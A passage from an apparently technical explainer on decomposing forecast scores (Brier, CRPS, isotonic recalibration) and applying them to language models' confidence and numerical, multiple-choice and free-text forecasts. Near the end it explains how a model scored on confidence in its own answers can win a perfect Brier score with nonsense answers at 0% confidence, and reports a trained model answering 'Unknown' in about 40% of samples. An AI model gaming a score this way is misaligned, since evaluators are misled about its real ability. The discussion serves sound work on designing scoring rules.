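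A single extra measure may not be enough to separate confidence from accuracy. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. GPT-5-nano had the best Brier score, 0.332, compared with 0.485 for Gemini-3-Flash. Both are worse than the 0.25 a model would get by stating 50% confidence every time. GPT-5-nano did better partly because its average confidence was 51%, compared with 89% for Gemini-3-Flash.

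The areas under the accuracy–rejection curve, 0.533 for Gemini-3-Flash and 0.178 for GPT-5-nano, don't show whose confidence is more informative, because the area also depends on accuracy. When a model's confidence is random, the area equals its accuracy. Gemini-3-Flash must have been right at least 39% of the time, because its ECE of 0.499 can't be smaller than the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy. It would therefore have a larger area than GPT-5-nano even if its confidence were random.

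Dividing DSC by UNC gives the share of a model's uncertainty that its confidence resolves. This is 60% for model A and 0% for model B. For the probe in Xi and colleagues' study, dividing RES by UNC gives 59% on TriviaQA and 7% on SimpleQA, although the Brier scores are similar.

Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, uses the equivalent ratio for the logarithmic score, which is the mutual information between confidence and correctness divided by the entropy of correctness. If the evaluator bins the confidence values and recalibrates each bin to its observed accuracy, the mutual information is the logarithmic DSC and the entropy is the logarithmic UNC. Cacioli corrects for chance by shuffling the confidence values 2,000 times and subtracting the average result, which would work for DSC too.

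On TriviaQA, the ratio was 0.30 for Llama-3-8B-Base, which was right 48% of the time, and 0.15 for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was right 63% of the time. Cacioli calculated these values after correcting errors in marking answers. Keeping only the more confident half of the answers raised Llama's accuracy by 26 percentage points and Gemma's by 17. Across the four models tested, a higher ratio always went with a larger gain, but so did a higher AUC.

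The ratio still depends partly on accuracy, as the earlier example of one ROC curve at two base rates showed. If model A answered correctly 90% of the time and its ROC curve stayed the same, its ratio would drop from 60% to 35%. An evaluator should therefore be careful when comparing the ratios of two models with very different accuracies.

Psychologists use another adjustment, the *M-ratio*, which compares how well a person's confidence separates right from wrong answers with how well it could, given their performance on the task. A ratio of 1 is ideal. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) found that GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium all scored below 1, and that their ranking depended on the task. Cacioli explains that the M-ratio requires a choice between two options. Open-ended questions don't offer one, and forcing them into this format puts the ratio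 close to 1 however good or bad the confidence is.

**Reweighting the answers** gives two models the same accuracy. Yang and colleagues recommend this as the default in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*. They give more weight to the more accurate model's wrong answers until its weighted accuracy matches the other model's, then recompute ECE and the Brier score. This reversed the ECE ranking in up to 53% of comparisons between small and large models from the same family, depending on how they measured confidence. They conclude that the larger models' advantage in calibration came partly from their higher accuracy.

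But reweighting can make a calibrated model look badly calibrated. To match model A's accuracy of 0.50, the evaluator would weight each of model B's wrong answers by 5 and each right answer by 0.56. Model B's stated confidence would still be 0.90, so its MCB would rise from 0 to 0.16 and its Brier score from 0.09 to 0.41. On questions it actually got right only half the time, model B might have stated 0.50. Reweighting always lowers the better model's accuracy but leaves its confidence unchanged, so it may cause some of the reversals.

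Whether accuracy distorts a comparison of calibration also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If two models always state 100% confidence, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 50%, their expected calibration errors (ECE) are 10 and 50 percentage points. That difference matters to someone who takes the models' confidence at face value, even though it comes entirely from their accuracy.

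Reweighting works better for DSC, because changing the balance of right and wrong answers doesn't affect the ROC curve. An evaluator can take MCB from the original answers and DSC from answers reweighted to a common accuracy. The accuracy chosen still affects the size of DSC, and can affect how the models rank if their ROC curves cross.

**Keeping only shared outcomes** is a stricter check. Yang and colleagues compare two models on the questions that both get right or both get wrong, a median of 78% of the total. The wrong answers show which model is more confident when both fail. But selecting questions by their outcome can also distort measured calibration. If model B correctly answers every question that model A does, the remaining questions are 50 that both get right and 10 that both get wrong. Model B's accuracy on these is 83%, so its constant confidence of 0.90 now looks too high.

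**Using a shared set of answers** solves the problem of UNC directly. Yang and colleagues pool both models' answers and ask each model how likely every answer in the pool is to be correct. The outcomes are then the same for both models, as with event forecasts, and the isotonic decomposition needs no adjustment. But judging a given answer is a different task from being confident in one's own, and a model may favour the answer it wrote. This check reversed the ECE ranking in 46% of cases on the open-ended benchmark FreshQA, the only one of the three checks to do so, and in 4% of cases on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro.

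Yang and colleagues therefore treat the shared pool as a diagnostic. It is the best of their three methods for comparing how well models judge answers, but the ratio and the reweighted DSC are better for measuring models' confidence in their own answers.

### One answer or the model's success rate

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish two things confidence could refer to. *Response calibration* concerns whether one answer is correct, so the outcome is 0 or 1. *Capability calibration* concerns the share $\mu$ of attempts that succeed, which can be any number from 0 to 1. They estimate $\mu$ by sampling 100 answers to each question.

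If a model states confidence $s$ for a question before answering it, $\mu$ is the true probability that a single answer will be correct. With $y$ as the outcome, the expected Brier penalty splits as it does for events:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(s-y)^2\right]=(s-\mu)^2+\mu(1-\mu).$$

The first term on the right is the penalty under capability calibration, and the second comes from the randomness of the answers.

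Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of attempts at half the questions and on 30% of attempts at the other half. Its overall accuracy is 60%.

| Confidence stated before answering | MCB | DSC | UNC, single answers | Brier score, single answers | UNC, success rates | Brier score, success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 every time | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.90 or 0.30 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0 |

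Changing the outcome leaves MCB and DSC unchanged and lowers UNC by 0.15, the average of $\mu(1-\mu)$. Here, 0.15 is the best possible Brier score on single answers for confidence stated in advance, though it may look mediocre.

The Brier score for success rates is the sum of miscalibration and information loss. An evaluator can estimate $\mu$, the model's success rate on a question, by asking the question again, whereas nobody can observe the true probability of an election result. Yang, Wu and colleagues call a forecaster perfectly calibrated only if its confidence equals $\mu$ on every question. Their requirement is stricter than calibration as defined here. A forecaster that states 0.60 every time is calibrated but doesn't meet their requirement.

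The randomness of a model's answers varies a lot between benchmarks. Yang, Wu and colleagues report the expected score for confidence drawn evenly at random between 0 and 1, which equals 1/3 minus the average of $\mu(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the model's success rate on a question. For Qwen3-8B, their figures imply that $\mu(1-\mu)$ averages 0.122 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.022 on SimpleQA. Someone who knew the model's success rate on every GPQA question would still have a Brier score of 0.122 when forecasting whether single answers are correct.

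They also recalibrated stated confidence with isotonic regression fitted on separate questions. For Qwen3-8B on SimpleQA, this lowered the Brier score for success rates from 0.467 to 0.027, so almost all of the original score was miscalibration. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, it raised the score slightly, from 0.019 to 0.022, because the stated confidence was already good enough that recalibrating it mostly added noise.

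If the model or a checker sees the answer before stating its confidence, scoring that confidence against whether the answer is correct can give the opposite ranking to scoring it against the model's success rate. Suppose a model answers a question correctly on half its attempts. A checker that recognises right and wrong answers states 1 or 0, so its Brier score is 0 against single answers but 0.25 against the success rate. Stating 0.50 every time scores 0.25 against single answers and 0 against the success rate. The checker is useful for deciding whether to trust an answer, and the success rate for deciding how many attempts to run.

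Yang, Wu and colleagues tested this by predicting how often at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, which is $1-(1-\mu)^k$ if each attempt succeeds at rate $\mu$. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 with 64 attempts, predictions based on perfect knowledge of whether one sampled answer was correct had a mean squared error of 0.154. Predictions from an imperfect probe trained to predict the success rate had an error of 0.013.

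A high DSC for single answers can also come mostly from separating easy questions from hard ones. When the model gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe in the study by Xi and colleagues separated them with an AUC of only about 0.65. Its AUC across all questions was 0.07 to 0.24 higher, depending on the benchmark. When Qwen3-14B answered each TriviaQA question 32 times, the answer with the highest probe score was right 77.8% of the time, hardly better than the 77.1% for the most common answer. At least one of the 32 answers was correct on 87.9% of the questions.

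## Does the method extend to numbers and to several categories?

When PAV merges forecasts of yes/no events, it replaces them with the group's event frequency, which is the average of the outcomes coded as 0 or 1. The algorithm works equally well with other numerical outcomes, such as inflation rates or case counts. The evaluator only has to choose a loss that fits the quantity the forecaster is supposed to state.

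### A predicted mean or quantile

A loss *matches* a summary of the outcome, such as its mean, if stating the true value of that summary gives the lowest expected loss. (Statisticians call such a loss consistent.) Squared error matches the mean. The $\alpha$-quantile is the value that the outcome stays at or below with probability $\alpha$, and its matching loss is

$$L_\alpha(x,y)=2\,\bigl(\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}-\alpha\bigr)(x-y),$$

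where $x$ is the forecast and $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. At $\alpha=0.5$ this is the absolute error, which matches the median. At $\alpha=0.9$, each unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast costs nine times as much as a unit by which it falls short.

Gneiting and Resin define the components as before. The reference is now the overall mean or quantile of the outcomes, and PAV gives each merged group its own mean or quantile. The identity $\bar S=\text{MCB}-\text{DSC}+\text{UNC}$ still holds, and MCB and DSC are still never negative.

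Suppose a model forecasts the number of new cases of a disease in five cities:

| Forecast | Outcome | Recalibrated mean | Recalibrated median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 20 | 30 | 22 | 24 |
| 30 | 24 | 22 | 24 |
| 40 | 12 | 22 | 24 |
| 50 | 56 | 56 | 56 |

The three middle outcomes fall as the forecasts rise, so PAV merges them. The overall mean is 26 and the overall median is 24.

| Forecasts read as | Loss | MCB | DSC | UNC | Mean loss |
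|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means | Squared error | 158.4 | 254.4 | 288.0 | 192.0 |
| Medians | Absolute error | 6.8 | 9.6 | 13.2 | 10.4 |

The bad forecast of 40 accounts for 82% of the total squared error but only 54% of the total absolute error. Even losses that match the same summary can lead to different conclusions. Squared error and Poisson deviance both match the mean, but in a motor-insurance example by Delong and Wüthrich, they rank two models' calibration in opposite orders.

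Some summaries of a distribution, such as its variance, have no matching loss, and recalibrating them can make a perfect forecast worse. Suppose each outcome is normally distributed with a variance of 1 around a mean that the forecaster knows, and the means themselves have a variance of 1 across cases. A forecaster who states the true distribution gives a variance of 1 every time. But the outcomes across all cases have a variance of 2, so recalibrating the stated variance would double it. Gneiting and Resin use this example to show that calibration of the whole distribution doesn't guarantee calibration of its variance, although it does guarantee calibration of its mean and quantiles.

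### A full predictive distribution

A forecaster can also state a whole distribution. Let $F(z)$ be the stated probability that the outcome is at most $z$. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) is

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz .$$

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the Brier score for the event "the outcome is at most $z$", added up over every threshold $z$. It also equals the average of $L_\alpha$ over all levels $\alpha$. CRPS has the same unit as the outcome, and for a forecaster who puts all the probability on one number it is the absolute error. If a forecaster gives 10, 20 and 30 a probability of one third each and the outcome is 24, the CRPS is 3.56, compared with 4 for a forecaster who puts all the probability on 20.

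In *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2024), Arnold, Walz and colleagues recalibrate such forecasts with *isotonic distributional regression* (IDR), which Alexander Henzi, Johanna Ziegel and Tilmann Gneiting introduced in 2021. One distribution counts as higher than another if it gives at least as much probability to exceeding every threshold. IDR finds the distributions with the lowest mean CRPS that keep the order of the original forecasts. If every pair of forecasts can be ordered, this is the same as running PAV separately at each threshold. The reference forecast is the distribution of all the outcomes in the evaluation set.

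If the five case forecasts are read as certainties, IDR replaces each of the three middle ones with a distribution that gives equal probability to 12, 24 and 30, the outcomes in that group. The mean CRPS falls from 10.4 to 2.4, while the reference scores 9.12. MCB is therefore 8.00, DSC is 6.72 and UNC is 9.12. The forecasts score better than the reference as medians (10.4 against 13.2) but worse as full distributions (10.4 against 9.12), because each one puts all its probability on a single value.

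The decomposition is exact, MCB and DSC are never negative, and UNC depends only on the outcomes. A forecaster who always states the same distribution gets a DSC of zero. MCB is zero only if IDR leaves every forecast unchanged. Older decompositions lack some of these properties. Hans Hersbach's, which meteorologists have used since 2000, can give a negative discrimination term. Adding up isotonic Brier decompositions over all thresholds avoids that, but the recalibrated probabilities can be inconsistent, such as a higher probability for "at most 10" than for "at most 20".

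Arnold and colleagues compared the methods on one-day-ahead forecasts of the amount of rain at Frankfurt Airport in 2015 and 2016. The forecasts came from the same 52 weather simulations as in the Niamey example. The mean CRPS was 0.75 mm and UNC was 1.21 mm.

| Recalibration | MCB | DSC |
|---|---|---|
| Hersbach's method (modified) | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| PAV at each threshold | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| PAV at each quantile level | 0.18 | 0.64 |
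| IDR | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Separate group for each distinct forecast | 0.75 | 1.21 |

The last row has the same defect as Murphy's formula when every forecast is different. Based on IDR, better calibration could have lowered the score from 0.75 to 0.41 mm. Some of that reduction is probably overfitting, because IDR has fewer constraints when many pairs of forecasts can't be ordered. But statistical corrections trained on earlier years also improved the score considerably, so a large part of the miscalibration was real.

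### What an MCB of zero means for a distribution

Calibration has only one meaning for yes/no events but several for numbers. The strictest, *auto-calibration*, requires outcomes to follow the stated distribution among all cases that share it. IDR tests *isotonic calibration*, which is slightly weaker but still implies that the stated probability for any threshold and the stated quantile at any level can be taken at face value.

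An example from Gneiting and Resin shows the difference. The outcome is 1, 2 or 3, and a forecaster states each of these distributions equally often:

| Stated probabilities of 1, 2 and 3 | Actual probabilities |
|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 |
| 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.40, 0.10, 0.50 |

The second forecast gives the outcome 2 a probability of 0.50, but that outcome happens 80% of the time. MCB is still zero, even with unlimited data. The stated distributions get higher from row to row, but the actual ones don't, and the best distributions that keep the stated order are the ones the forecaster already gave. Stating the actual probabilities would lower the mean CRPS from 0.417 to 0.387.

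### When distributions cannot be ordered

IDR needs pairs of forecasts that can be ordered. The cumulative distribution functions of two normal distributions with different standard deviations always cross, so neither is higher at every threshold. If no two forecasts can be ordered, IDR puts all the probability for each case on the outcome that occurred. MCB then equals the whole score, and DSC equals UNC.

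Arnold and colleagues therefore ignore crossings far out in the tails. They cut off all distributions at limits that contain every outcome, and widen the limits until the cut changes the mean CRPS by less than a thousandth. For example, a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 2 crosses one with mean 14 and standard deviation 3 at 2, which is four standard deviations below each mean. If the lower limit is above 2, the second distribution counts as higher. In one set of neural-network forecasts in the study, no pairs were comparable before this step, and about 90% or more were comparable afterwards.

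IDR doesn't help with the logarithmic score for continuous quantities, because that score needs a probability density and IDR's recalibrated distributions put their probability on separate points. Its computing time also grows with the square of the number of cases, so Arnold and colleagues recommend it for fewer than 100,000 cases.

### Numerical forecasts by language models

Recent studies of language models' numerical forecasts use these losses but don't split them into MCB and DSC. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions drawn from news articles, such as the size of the 2025 silver deficit. All of the models were overconfident. With access to a news archive, intervals from the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, contained the true value 79.1% of the time, and those from the worst, DeepSeek v3.2, 61.5%.

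Coverage is an overall average, so intervals that are too wide on some questions can offset intervals that are too narrow on others. It also doesn't reward informative intervals. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore add an interval score, which is the interval's width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, both measured on a logarithmic scale. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same coverage (74.6% and 75.3%), but GPT-5.1 had a clearly better interval score. The score is ten times the sum of the quantile losses for the two bounds, at levels 0.05 and 0.95. An evaluator could therefore run PAV on each bound to check whether GPT-5.1's advantage came from calibration or discrimination.

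A model could get a high DSC against the overall quantile just by knowing how large each kind of quantity usually is. The same problem arises with yes/no questions that have different base rates. The last known value of each quantity would be a harder reference to beat.

Qin and Andriushchenko also report that coverage falls for larger quantities, from above 80% for most models when the true value is between 1 and 10 to below 65% when it exceeds 100,000. This drop probably exaggerates the problem. Grouping by the true value puts unexpectedly high outcomes among the large values, so even a calibrated forecaster would tend to have lower coverage there. Grouping by the forecast, as PAV does, avoids this bias.

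Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that yes/no and numerical forecasts can rank models in opposite ways. The models forecast the course of simulated strategy games, giving five quantiles for each quantity. At the longest horizon, more capable models tended to have a worse CRPS, with a rank correlation of −0.42 between capability and accuracy across 28 models. On yes/no questions about the same games, the correlation was +0.45.

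For quantities that often decline during a game, splitting the loss by quantile showed that the correlation for the 90% quantile fell from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest, while the correlation for the 10% quantile hardly changed. More capable models detected rapid growth and extrapolated it, which increased their loss when the growth stopped. The correlation was −0.62 in simulated epidemics, where growth speeds up and then collapses, but +0.61 when steady growth was followed by the same kind of collapse.

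A few enormous errors can dominate a mean CRPS. One model's median forecasts for Brazilian prices in the late 1980s were about seven million times too high. But outliers don't seem to explain the whole pattern, since the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-405B had a CRPS at least ten times the base version's on 63% of a set of simulated epidemics.

The split by quantile shows which quantiles the loss comes from, but not whether recalibration would reduce it. If the capable models' highest 90% quantiles are consistently too high, PAV would lower them, and the loss would be mostly miscalibration. If those quantiles are too high in some series but right in others that the model doesn't distinguish from them, recalibration would help much less. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which presents the game benchmark, separates calibration errors from discrimination errors only for the yes/no questions.

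### Several unordered categories

Categories with an order, such as low, medium and high, can be numbered and treated like the outcomes 1, 2 and 3 above. The candidates in an election have no such order. The Brier score for $K$ categories is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k-y_k)^2,$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the category that occurs and 0 for the rest. With two categories, this is twice the usual Brier score.

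Bröcker's population decomposition carries over unchanged to several categories, with vectors of probabilities in place of single numbers. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado state it for any finite set of categories and any proper score. The true probabilities for each stated vector are difficult to estimate, however. PAV requires forecasts to be ordered from lowest to highest, but no vector can be higher than another in every category, because raising one category's probability always lowers another's. For example, (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) is higher than (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for the second category and lower for the other two.

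The simplest way around this is to run PAV on *one category at a time*. The components of the separate decompositions add up to those of the total score. This loses errors that depend on the combination of probabilities. Suppose a forecaster states each of these vectors equally often for candidates A, B and C:

| Stated probabilities | Actual probabilities |
|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 |
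| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |

When the forecaster gives A a probability of 0.2, A wins 30% of the time in one row and 10% in the other, so it wins 20% of the time overall. The errors cancel in the same way for every stated value, so all three decompositions give an MCB of zero. Recalibrating whole probability vectors would instead give an MCB of 0.02 and raise DSC from 0.04 to 0.06. In real samples, the separately recalibrated probabilities may also not add up to 1.

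Evaluators can instead look at *the top category only*, as most studies that use ECE do. Each case then has one yes/no outcome, whether the category the model rated most likely occurred, and ordinary PAV applies. *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques* (Arad and Rosset, 2025) points out that this approach treats (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) as identical. Models also no longer share a UNC, as with answer confidence.

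*Coarser groupings* divide the categories into two sets, such as government and opposition candidates. Ordinary PAV then works on the total probability of one set, and UNC is the same for every model. However, this hides errors within a set. With three categories, grouping adds nothing to taking one category at a time, because any split into two sets leaves one category alone.

*Parametric recalibration* adjusts all the probabilities in a forecast together, so they still add up to 1. Temperature scaling fits a single constant, while matrix scaling fits a logistic regression to all the categories together. MCB then measures only the errors that the chosen formula can correct. With temperature scaling, DSC can also be negative, because the formula can produce equal probabilities for all categories but not the base rates. Matrix scaling with intercepts can produce both the base rates and the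 original forecasts, so neither component is negative if the evaluator fits it with the logarithmic score on the evaluation data. But it has many parameters, so it can overfit, and it can't handle a stated probability of 0 without an adjustment.

Arad and Rosset propose two isotonic methods for whole probability vectors. NA-FIR applies the same non-decreasing curve to every category's probability and divides the results by their sum. It chooses the curve that gives the best logarithmic score after this division. PAV alone can't find that curve, because the division links the categories, so Arad and Rosset start from the PAV solution and improve it by random search. SCIR sorts each vector and recalibrates the total probability of the top one, two, three and more categories.

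They fitted these methods on separate data for 75 image and text classifiers. NA-FIR had the best average rank on the logarithmic score for five of the seven datasets. Isotonic regression on one category at a time ranked behind the uncalibrated models for five of the seven, probably because PAV assigns probabilities at or near zero to categories that sometimes occur. SCIR often had the best ECE for the top category, but it took about two hours on a dataset with 1,000 categories.

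These results support NA-FIR as a way to improve forecasts, but it lacks the properties that make PAV useful for a decomposition. Its curve is specific to the logarithmic score, and the search may miss the best curve. A flat curve gives equal probabilities rather than base rates, so DSC can be negative here too.

### Multiple-choice forecasts by language models

In forecasting questions for language models, the options also change from question to question. The first option may be a candidate in one question and a film in the next, so there is no fixed category to recalibrate. Some benchmarks avoid this problem by scoring only the option the model chose.

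*WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) scores only the model's confidence in its chosen option on the 46 multiple-choice questions among its 345. If a model chooses an option with confidence $c$, the penalty is $(1-c)^2$ if the option is right and $c^2$ if it is wrong. These penalties have all the problems of answer confidence for comparing models, but the paper averages them together with the scores for event forecasts on 238 yes/no questions.

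Like any Brier score for answer confidence, the rule can reward a bad answer. Suppose three candidate answers have chances of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 of being correct. A model that states the true chance as its confidence has an expected penalty of 0.25 if it gives the most likely answer, but 0.0475 if it gives the least likely one. Chi and colleagues also report accuracy, which would reveal if a model were choosing unlikely answers.

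The remaining 61 questions ask for a quantity or a time and have no probability score. For quantities, a single number counts as correct if it is within 10% of the true value, and an interval counts as correct if it contains that value. A model can therefore do well by stating a very wide interval.

A better approach is to ask for a probability for every option and treat each option as a yes/no event. With four options per question, the base rate is 0.25 and UNC is 0.1875 for every model. Ordinary PAV then gives MCB and DSC. This assumes that a stated 0.30 means the same for every option, which is reasonable when the options have no fixed identity. Exactly one option per question occurs, so the evaluator should resample whole questions when estimating the sampling error. The recalibrated probabilities for a question may not add up to 1, which matters little for a diagnosis but would matter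 to anyone using them as forecasts.

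## What breaks when the outcome is free text?

Many forecasting questions come without a list of options. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 questions with short written answers. One asks whom Ukraine's parliament will confirm as prime minister by 17 July 2025. The answer was Yulia Svyrydenko.

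The isotonic decomposition needs a fixed set of outcomes, a probability for each, a rule for deciding when two wordings mean the same outcome, an order for isotonic regression, and a base-rate forecast as the reference. A yes/no question provides all five, while the prime minister question provides only an imperfect rule for matching wordings.

### What is missing

A multiple-choice question has a fixed list of outcomes. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), for example, asks for a probability for each option and requires them to add up to one. The prime minister question has no such list, so the forecaster has to think of a name before giving it a probability. Chandak and colleagues consider this an advantage, because foresight often means thinking of possibilities that nobody had listed.

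Without a list of possible outcomes, a forecaster can't give each one a probability. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) calls it generally impractical to enumerate and score all possible answers, especially for models that reason at length first. A model might give three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. That leaves 0.2 for all other answers, and the Brier score over all categories depends on how the model would divide it among them.

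The matching rule has to treat "Geoffrey Hinton" and "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" as the same person. Chandak and colleagues use two other language models as graders to judge this. The graders agreed on about 97% of responses, and manual checks found them right at least 95% of the time. But good pairwise judgements aren't enough to sort answers into separate outcomes. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that the matching relation must be symmetric and transitive, so if A matches B and B matches C, then A must match C. Vague answers break transitivity, since "a serving minister" could match two ministers who don't match each other.

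Names also have no order from low to high, and the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm (PAV) requires one. With a fixed set of candidates, an evaluator could run PAV on one candidate at a time. With free text, Svyrydenko may be a plausible answer to only one question in the dataset, which leaves a single outcome to recalibrate on.

The base rate fails for the same reason. Chandak and colleagues' test set has 302 questions. If all the answers are different, a constant forecast of the overall frequencies gives each answer a probability of 1/302 on every question. Its Brier score over all categories is $1-1/302$, or about 0.997. Giving every answer a probability of 0 would score 1, so the base-rate forecast is hardly better than no forecast. Base rates make more sense for months and colours, but these are only 2.5% of the answers in the training set, while names of people and places are about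 65%.

### Scoring one answer as a yes/no event

The usual fix is to ask the model for a single answer and the probability $q$ that it is right. The outcome $y$ is 1 if the answer matches the truth and 0 otherwise. The forecast $q$ is answer confidence, so PAV works again, but the uncertainty term (UNC) now depends on the model's accuracy $a$.

Chandak and colleagues use the score

$$S'(q,y)=\begin{cases}1-(1-q)^2 & \text{if the answer matches,}\\ -q^2 & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

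A higher $S'$ is better, and a stated probability of $q = 0$ scores 0 whether the answer is right or wrong. The score is derived from the Brier score over all categories, assuming the forecaster gives every unnamed answer a probability of 0. The penalty is then $(1-q)^2$ for a right answer. For a wrong answer, it is $q^2$ for the named answer plus 1 for the true answer. Subtracting the penalty from 1 gives $S'$.

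Both cases fit into one expression, $S'=y-(q-y)^2$. The mean of $S'$ is therefore accuracy minus the ordinary Brier score for answer confidence. Substituting the isotonic decomposition, with $\text{UNC}=a(1-a)$, gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\overline{S'}&=a-\text{BS}\\
&=a-\bigl(\text{MCB}-\text{DSC}+a(1-a)\bigr)\\
&=a^2+\text{DSC}-\text{MCB}.
\end{aligned}$$

In the earlier discussion of answer confidence, Model A is right half the time and its confidence is informative, while Model B is right 90% of the time and always states 0.90. Their Brier scores are close, at 0.11 and 0.09, but their mean single-answer scores are 0.39 and 0.81 because the $a^2$ term gives credit for right answers.

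Under the formula, a forecast of 0 scores 0 for every model, however accurate, so it can also serve as a shared reference. Relative to that reference, a model's recalibrated forecasts gain $a^2+\text{DSC}$, and miscalibration reduces that gain by MCB. UNC no longer differs between models. But $a^2+\text{DSC}$ combines how often a model's answers are right with how well its forecasts separate right answers from wrong ones, so an evaluator should report the two parts separately.

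With this formula, a reader can split published results. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 free-text questions and tested it on 207 others:

| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | Mean $S'$ | $a^2$ | DSC − MCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.193 | −0.009 | 0.037 | −0.046 |
| After training | 0.224 | 0.086 | 0.050 | 0.036 |

The score rose by 0.095, of which better answers account for only 0.013 and better confidence for 0.082. With 207 questions, the gain in accuracy could be due to chance. Training instead on 20,000 yes/no questions raised the score only to 0.004, and training on free-text questions alone didn't help on yes/no questions from Metaculus. Thinking of a likely answer and judging how likely a given event is therefore seem to be partly separate skills.

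$S'$ is also the reward in RLCR, the training method that Damani and colleagues introduced. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which were missing. A version rewarded only for right answers had an accuracy of 0.630, a Brier score of 0.37 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37. A model with that accuracy that always stated 100% confidence would have the same Brier score and ECE, with an MCB of 0.137 and a DSC of 0. The RLCR version had almost the same accuracy, 0.621, but a Brier score of 0.21 and an ECE of 0.03. Its DSC exceeds its MCB by about 0.025. The mean of $S'$ rises from 0.26 to 0.41, entirely because the model's stated confidence is better.

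### What a single answer leaves out

Suppose two forecasters both name the same losing candidate with probability 0.45. The first also gave the eventual winner 0.40 and a third candidate 0.15. The second gave the winner 0 and two other losing candidates 0.40 and 0.15. Both get an $S'$ of −0.20. On the same scale, the Brier score over all candidates would be 0.415 for the first forecaster and −0.385 for the second. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters may have other guesses in mind and would ideally report them all.

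Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) partly address this problem in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* by training Qwen3-8B to give three different answers, each with its own probability. If only one answer can be right, the probabilities can add up to at most one. The calibration part of the reward is the average squared error over the three answers. On questions with missing paragraphs, the average number of right answers per set was 0.27, compared with 0.22 for three separate samples from a model trained to give one answer. On medical cases with several acceptable diagnoses, it rose from 0.65 to 0.77. But the accuracy of a single answer fell from 0.55 to 0.43.

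An evaluator can run PAV on all three answers together, as with multiple-choice options. This gives credit for a good second guess. Any leftover probability still goes to a single "someone else" category.

### Why a wrong answer can get a perfect score

Whenever a model is scored on its confidence in its own answers, it can get a perfect Brier score by giving nonsense answers with a stated probability of 0. For example, it could answer "Napoleon" when asked who the prime minister is. If it does this on every question, its accuracy, MCB, DSC and UNC are all zero.

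The incentive also exists when the model has a reasonable guess. An honest 0.40 for the favourite has an expected penalty of 0.24, and naming someone impossible is better unless the model is certain of the right answer.

$S'$ removes this incentive because an honest answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p^2$, which is 0.16 for the favourite and 0 for Napoleon. Damani and colleagues extend this result to any bounded proper score, if correctness has enough weight.

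This doesn't extend to the logarithmic score. If the reward is 1 for a right answer minus the logarithmic penalty, an honest guess with less than about a 65% chance of being right has a negative expected reward, so answering "Napoleon" with 0% confidence is the better choice. Giving correctness more weight shrinks this range but can't eliminate it, because for very unlikely answers the expected logarithmic penalty is many times the chance of being right.

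$S'$ gives a model little incentive to guess on hard questions, because $p^2$ is tiny when $p$ is small. A guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.0025, hardly more than a non-answer. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model with $S'$ alone, which they call the Brier-only reward, it answered "Unknown" with a confidence near 0 in about 40% of samples. They then added 1 to the reward for a right answer, which raises the expected reward for the 5% guess to 0.0525. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of samples, accuracy improved, and the mean of $S'$ did not fall.

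Non-answers can also mislead an evaluator who looks only at the score's components. Suppose the best available guess has a 30% chance of being right on 60 questions and a 5% chance on 40 harder ones. Two models are calibrated, but one answers "Unknown" with 0% confidence on the harder questions, while the other always gives its best guess.

| Behaviour on the hard questions | Accuracy | DSC | UNC | Brier score | Mean $S'$ | Accuracy + mean $S'$ |
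|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" at 0% | 0.18 | **0.022** | 0.148 | **0.126** | 0.054 | 0.234 |
| Best guess at 5% | **0.20** | 0.015 | 0.160 | 0.145 | **0.055** | **0.255** |

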